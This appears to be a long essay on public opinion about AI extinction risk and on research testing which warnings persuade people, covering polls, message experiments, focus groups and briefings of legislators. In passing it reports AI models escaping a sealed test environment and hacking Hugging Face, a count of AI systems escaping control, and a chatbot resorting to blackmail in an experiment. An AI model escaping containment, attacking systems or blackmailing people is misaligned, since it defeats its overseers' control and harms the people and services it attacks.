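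In *Better Images of AI* (2023), a guide for editors and picture libraries, Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte argue that the usual pictures of white robots, glowing brains and falling computer code misrepresent what AI can do and hide the people who build and use it. The text of news articles about AI is often less alarming than the pictures. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI and found that it had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fear of losing control of AI had grown towards the end of that period.

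When Stephen Cave and colleagues asked a representative sample of British people what AI was, 25 percent said it meant robots. *Scary Robots* (2019), which reports the survey, also found that most of the common stories about AI's future made people more worried than excited. But none of this research tested the same warning with different pictures, so it does not show whether a picture of a robot makes the warning less believable, more frightening, or both.

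Surveys have mostly found that people who watch more science fiction are less afraid of AI, which is evidence against the claim that films taught people to fear it. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults for *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016) and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. The films may not have reassured them, since people who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction. Attitudes also depend on how the technology is used, as devoted viewers were more opposed than others to autonomous weapons.

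### What people think in late 2026

Most Americans now say they are concerned about AI, so the resemblance between AI warnings and films can't be keeping very many people from worrying. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, 64 percent said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said it was too slow.

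Perceived probability is harder to establish because answers vary widely. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. A typical audience would therefore include many people who nearly rule out extinction from AI and many who already think it alarmingly likely.

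This makes the reaction to Coxon's post surprising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among people who learned that AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. Ordinary Americans had given similar numbers. They may have picked a number without much thought, or been shocked mainly that the people building AI agreed with them. Axios compares the researchers to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who hears the warning that way thinks of a product with a known defect and is less likely to be reminded of a film.

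People are also less likely to name AI as a danger when it isn't suggested to them. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. YouGov had asked a similar question in 2023 but let people choose from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (2024) | Chosen from a list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
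| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

YouGov's respondents chose fewer causes on average, which should have lowered all the figures in its column, but the figure for AI was nearly twice as high. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may leave it out because they fear looking silly. A list would help with both, since it mentions AI and presents it as an acceptable answer. Asteroids have also been the subject of ridiculous films, but people named them nearly three times as often as AI. They could be thinking of the extinction of the dinosaurs, whereas AI has no such precedent.

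None of these polls measured how high a priority people give the danger. The 59 percent who agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 accepted that AI belongs among the world's priorities, but they did not have to give anything up for it. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before most of them heard warnings about extinction. Some of the 64 percent who want slower development may be worried about these problems.

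### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two of the company's leading models had got out of the sealed-off system in which it was testing them. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. People who warn of such risks can now point to an event, as asteroid scientists could after a comet hit Jupiter.

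The break-in weakens some of the objections from 2023 more than others. It is hard to maintain that AI will only do what people program it to do when a company has lost control of its own models during a test. The complaint about Siri is also less convincing now. Even *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which 25 Fields Medal winners criticised AI companies, accepts that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. But breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing everyone, so people can still doubt that AI will cause extinction. The incident is also no reason to care less about climate change.

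A sceptic can accept that the incidents happened and still oppose regulation, as Greenhut does in his column for the R Street Institute. He cites a British report that counted 1,664 real cases of AI systems escaping control in some way in 2026, and writes that it reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He does not dispute the report, but argues that all technologies have good and bad sides, and that legislators who struggle to reform a motor vehicle department have no hope of controlling systems that their own makers don't understand. More evidence of danger would not change his answer, because his objection is about whether a government can do anything about the danger rather than whether it is real.

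Trump's government has also acted on dangers that he ridicules. In June 2026 it blocked the release of two Anthropic models for several weeks because of "national security concerns". In September Trump called an AI takeover a hoax and, in the same series of posts, boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A week later he wrote that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to".

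Heads of government have since discussed human control of AI seriously. In November Trump and President Xi Jinping of China talked about AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. His office says in the statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain will seek an international agreement when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

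These statements make the subject less embarrassing for other officials to raise, as NASA's planetary defence office did for asteroids. They do not show that the leaders expect machines to take over, because "human control" can also mean that a person must approve a military strike. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described part of the agreement between Trump and Xi in those terms. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that promise.

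## Which warnings about AI persuade people

People who campaign for limits on AI disagree about what to tell the public. Some would start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, while others would say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, but they did not all measure the same outcome, and several of them work for groups that campaign on AI risk.

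### Choosing between messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health ranked in between. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

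Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But they had already concluded from a survey in five countries that warnings about everyday harms would move more people, and they ran the test to confirm this.

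The study used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. They picked the most and least compelling of the four, and saw each message about three times overall. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. Forcing a choice stops people from rating every message highly, but it only ranks the messages against each other.

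| Message about | Rosa's chance of signing a petition | Tom's chance of signing a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 90% | 8% |
| Children | 85% | 6% |
| Weapons | 80% | 4% |
| Extinction | 75% | 2% |

Rosa and Tom would both pick jobs as the most compelling message and extinction as the least. The researchers would record the same answers from both, although Rosa would probably sign any of the petitions and Tom would sign none.

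A message can also rank low even if people believe it. Someone may accept that AI could cause extinction but doubt that a petition would prevent it, or care more about keeping a job next year. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

Because each theme had only three messages, one badly chosen message can greatly lower a theme's average score. This happened to the mental health theme, where people disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

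The people surveyed also only predicted what they would do, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In separate focus groups, participants cared about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The jobs theme ranked first, but it may therefore lead to fewer letters to politicians than its ranking suggests. Results were more consistent for the messages about children, all three of which did well.

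Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction did badly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Films may add to the problem by making an AI takeover look like the work of a supervillain. The researchers acknowledge that they took these explanations from other fields and did not test them on warnings about AI.

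### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

The editors of *Nature* shared the critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity distract people from its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar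 across topics.

The researchers then asked whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average answer, compared with reading nothing. A dash means the experiment did not include the question in that form.

| Question | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
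|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harm? (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause present harms? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are present harms? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great is the impact of present harms? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

With this many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. After a correction for that, the effect on existential harm remained clear in both experiments, and so did the first increase for present harms. The one result that fits the editors' fear, the drop of 0.42, was borderline after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The extinction headlines therefore made people somewhat more willing to believe in an extreme danger, with little or no reduction in their concern about ordinary ones.

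People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they took the statements about existential harm literally. A ten-point scale may not let people rate anything as much worse than "very bad". People may also respond weakly to the size of a harm, as they did when researchers asked how much they would pay for cleaner water.

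In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding for individuals but notes that it doesn't settle what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers these wider effects and finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate problems, because attention to those problems has held steady or grown alongside it. Attention could have grown even more without such talk, but there is no way to test this.

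### What people think after reading a warning

Several researchers have asked people similar questions before and after they read about the dangers of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. After reading, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

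The articles clearly made AI look worse. The Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed anyone's mind about humans losing control of AI, perhaps partly because the questions after the reading were different from those before it.

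These readers' loss of confidence in testing could make it harder for a speaker to argue for compulsory safety tests, because fear appeals tend to work better when the audience believes in the remedy.

The other 718 people in the experiment read neutral articles. Half of the versions described AI systems in human terms, such as by saying they "think", and the rest avoided such words. The wording made almost no difference to what people thought about jobs, responsibility, safety or control. Removing human-sounding language from a warning is therefore unlikely to change readers' reactions much, at least after a single reading, although critics often complain that such language misleads the public.

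The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, tested news articles and videos about AI on 500 Americans and Dutch people. Georgiadis reports in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* that their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, and participants could easily guess the purpose of a question about extinction that followed a warning about it, which may have influenced their answers.

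*AI x-risk in the news*, a second test by the same group, found that an article from The Economist made 52 percent of readers more aware of the danger, while items from Fox News did so for about 30 percent. Trust in the outlet might explain the gap, but each outlet had published a different story, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the publisher from that of the text.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a still larger effect. In a pilot, 79 percent of participants said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. People may exaggerate how much they changed their minds, so asking them the same question before and after they read gives better evidence.

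Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, were less sure what they wanted to find, and their poll showed a much smaller effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll. Each person gave a probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and gave a probability again. Afterwards, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

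One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, labelled as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but containing only a prediction that AI would contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although only two arguments did less to raise their estimates. If people can find an irrelevant argument compelling, asking them which message they find most compelling is a doubtful way to choose one. Trippenbach and colleagues relied on that question, though they asked a larger sample and made people choose between messages.

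Appeals to expert opinion raised estimates least. One reader suggested that this may have been because some people lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, but estimates in the poll had started at an average of 24 percent, and half had started above 11. A campaigner would call that a backfire, while someone who trusts the experts would say that the public had become better informed.

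In a poll that AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", arguments about people misusing powerful tools, or about change that comes too fast, were more persuasive than arguments about a new kind of being that competes with humanity. Arguments about a competing being are more like a film plot, so the result is weak evidence that resembling a film makes a warning less persuasive. The poll had about fifty people per argument, so the order could easily change if it were repeated.

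In an early round, the researchers printed unanswered counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, as earlier research on two-sided messages would predict.

### One victim or many

Speakers can also choose between describing one person and giving the size of the problem. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several dangers from AI, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics.

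Every story raised concern, but stories about a single victim raised more. Readers also found them more vivid, and an analysis of the answers suggested that vividness explained the difference. The most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports.

A made-up event moved readers more than real ones did, even though people might be expected to discount fiction. However, the story was about nerve agents, which readers know exist and have killed people. They would have to accept much more in a story about a machine uprising. The researchers measured concern, so the result does not show that readers thought an attack more likely or wanted money spent on preventing one.

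Extinction is hard to describe through one victim's story because it has no single victim. A speaker can invent one, such as a nurse living through the last week of a catastrophe, but a careful listener may start to dispute the details.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarizes its argument. Nate Soares, who wrote it with Yudkowsky and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. One was that AI systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience then asked questions.

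In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

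| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. They had started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so having more room to rise doesn't explain the difference. It may be that the arguments were new to them, while people who knew the subject had already taken the arguments into account. Experts' estimates fell, but that result comes from only two people and could be chance.

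The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to please him, even anonymously. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. The results show that a plain warning of extinction need not put off willing listeners, but persuading someone who comes across the warning by accident is much harder.

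### A real incident instead of company leaders

Focus groups run by the American research company Engagious come closest to testing how a speaker should handle the comparison with films. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, one in late July and one in August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met in separate groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence, so researchers can see where a speech gains or loses them.

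The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, perhaps because, like the Republican senators, they distrusted the companies' motives. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's September post backing Coxon as a blunder or marketing.

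In its August script, Engagious replaced the three leaders with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering to the July groups now seemed plausible. The script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants named other films and series it reminded them of, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but still found the warning more believable than the July groups had.

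Several things changed between the two rounds, so the groups do not establish that speakers should admit the resemblance to a film and then describe a real event. The second script acknowledged science fiction, replaced the company leaders with the break-in, and swapped a weak line about AI making people dumber for a stronger one about AI being dehumanising. More details of the break-in had also become public. Engagious credits the incident with most of the improvement, which is plausible, but the remark about Hollywood may have helped, done nothing or done slight harm. The company calls the effect sizable without giving scores.

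A proper test would need at least four scripts. Two would cite company leaders and two would describe the incident, and one script in each pair would also mention science fiction. If researchers assigned people to the scripts at random, they could measure the effects of the incident and the science-fiction remark separately, and see whether the remark works only when a real event follows it.

Engagious's July participants supported all six policies the script proposed, including a "kill switch" and a duty to report dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The August script made the catastrophe more believable, but support for the policies had not depended on that belief. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

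The groups also heard a script praising AI, and many did not believe its promises of longer lives, abundant food and a booming economy. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* found that American voters agreed more with calls for caution than with sweeping praise. Only 38 percent agreed with the most popular optimistic statement, Altman's prediction that faster scientific progress would bring enormous gains. People who find a machine takeover far-fetched may find such promises far-fetched too.

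### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to ban superintelligence, and since late 2024 its staff have been asking legislators to sign a statement that mentions extinction. Staffers and members of Parliament who saw the wording in advance said that nobody would sign it. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 British legislators had signed by February 2026.

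García Martínez, who led the briefings described in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), had learned not to open by simply claiming that AI poses an extinction risk. A legislator who hears this from a stranger will ask how, she explains, and the stranger has little authority to answer. She therefore showed legislators the 2023 CAIS statement and its signatories, let them find names they knew, and only then explained what worried these people. If a legislator suspected company leaders of hype, she pointed to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked losing shares worth millions.

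Expert opinion thus seemed to work well in these meetings, although it did worst in the AI Impacts poll. Poll respondents saw a number from unnamed experts and would never have to defend their answers. Legislators saw famous names and needed a reason they could repeat to voters and colleagues who asked why they had signed.

Few legislators seem to have mentioned films. One staffer said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and a legislator was sure that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Another legislator interrupted halfway through to ask what they could do about it. After that, García Martínez began to bring up practical steps earlier in conversations.

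The first signatures were the hardest to get. Once about 40 or 50 legislators had signed, they began introducing the campaigners to colleagues, and support grew faster. If fear of ridicule had held some people back, a list of respectable names would have reassured them. But AI was also improving rapidly, and harms such as sexual deepfakes were in the news, so the subject would probably have become easier to raise anyway.

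*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatures from legislators by 5 May 2026. Nearly half of the legislators it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. The campaign gained about 94 signatures a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns asked for different things. Lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

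ControlAI never tried a milder statement on a similar set of legislators, so nobody knows whether leaving out "extinction" would have won more signatures or fewer. Legislators who accepted a meeting may also have been more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. And a legislator could sign the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. It reports that Nobel laureates and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, praises AI's benefits for science and medicine, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

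In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed giving the government power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the House of Commons had not considered the proposal by early May. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators in September with two speakers who would not be there to sell a company's products: Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

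### The case for starting with present harms

The main argument for leading with jobs and children is that most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few rank it among the country's biggest problems, and politicians respond to what voters put first. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore think campaigners should link AI to problems that voters already rank highly. In their account, searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025 after reports that teenagers had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

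A law passed in response to a chatbot that harms a child can also reduce larger dangers. Compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers would also apply to a system that might escape control. People can support these laws without agreeing on whether that danger is real. Focusing on present harms also avoids the comparison with films almost entirely, since people don't associate a company replacing its call centre with *The Terminator*.

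Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this could go wrong. A government might respond to public anger with age limits and warning labels, and the pressure would ease before anyone had built the means to control more powerful systems. They say campaigners would have to keep connecting each new harm to the case for broader rules, and they have no evidence yet that this works for AI. Their precedent is the environmental movement, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy, but they call it an analogy, not a prediction.

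### The case for stating the extreme risk plainly

Campaigners who prefer plain speaking appeal first to honesty. García Martínez argues that someone who believes humanity may die out does not help legislators by hiding that belief. A speaker who talks only about jobs may also lose the audience's trust when listeners learn what the speaker was really worried about.

Plain warnings have also spread further than many strategists expected. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The group cautions that the measure is rough, and AI's progress probably raised the share more than any campaign did. Still, AI would be unlikely to come to mind so often if most people dismissed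 the warnings on hearing them.

Bluntness attracts attention. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. But not everyone who helps to spread such warnings is convinced by them. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a paid collaboration with ControlAI, told the newspaper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

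Extreme language may do harm that no survey of beliefs would detect. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had mentioned the book that Soares later discussed at Harvard. One attack cannot show how a book affects its readers, but the experiments with dystopian fiction also found that such stories made people more willing to excuse violence.

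The choice between the strategies depends partly on which law the speaker wants. Voters who care about jobs and children can support audits, testing and liability without thinking about extinction. But a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up possible cures and inventions, and lost jobs alone would hardly justify that. So campaigners who want a ban have to explain the extreme risk at some point, even if they begin with something else, as the August script did.
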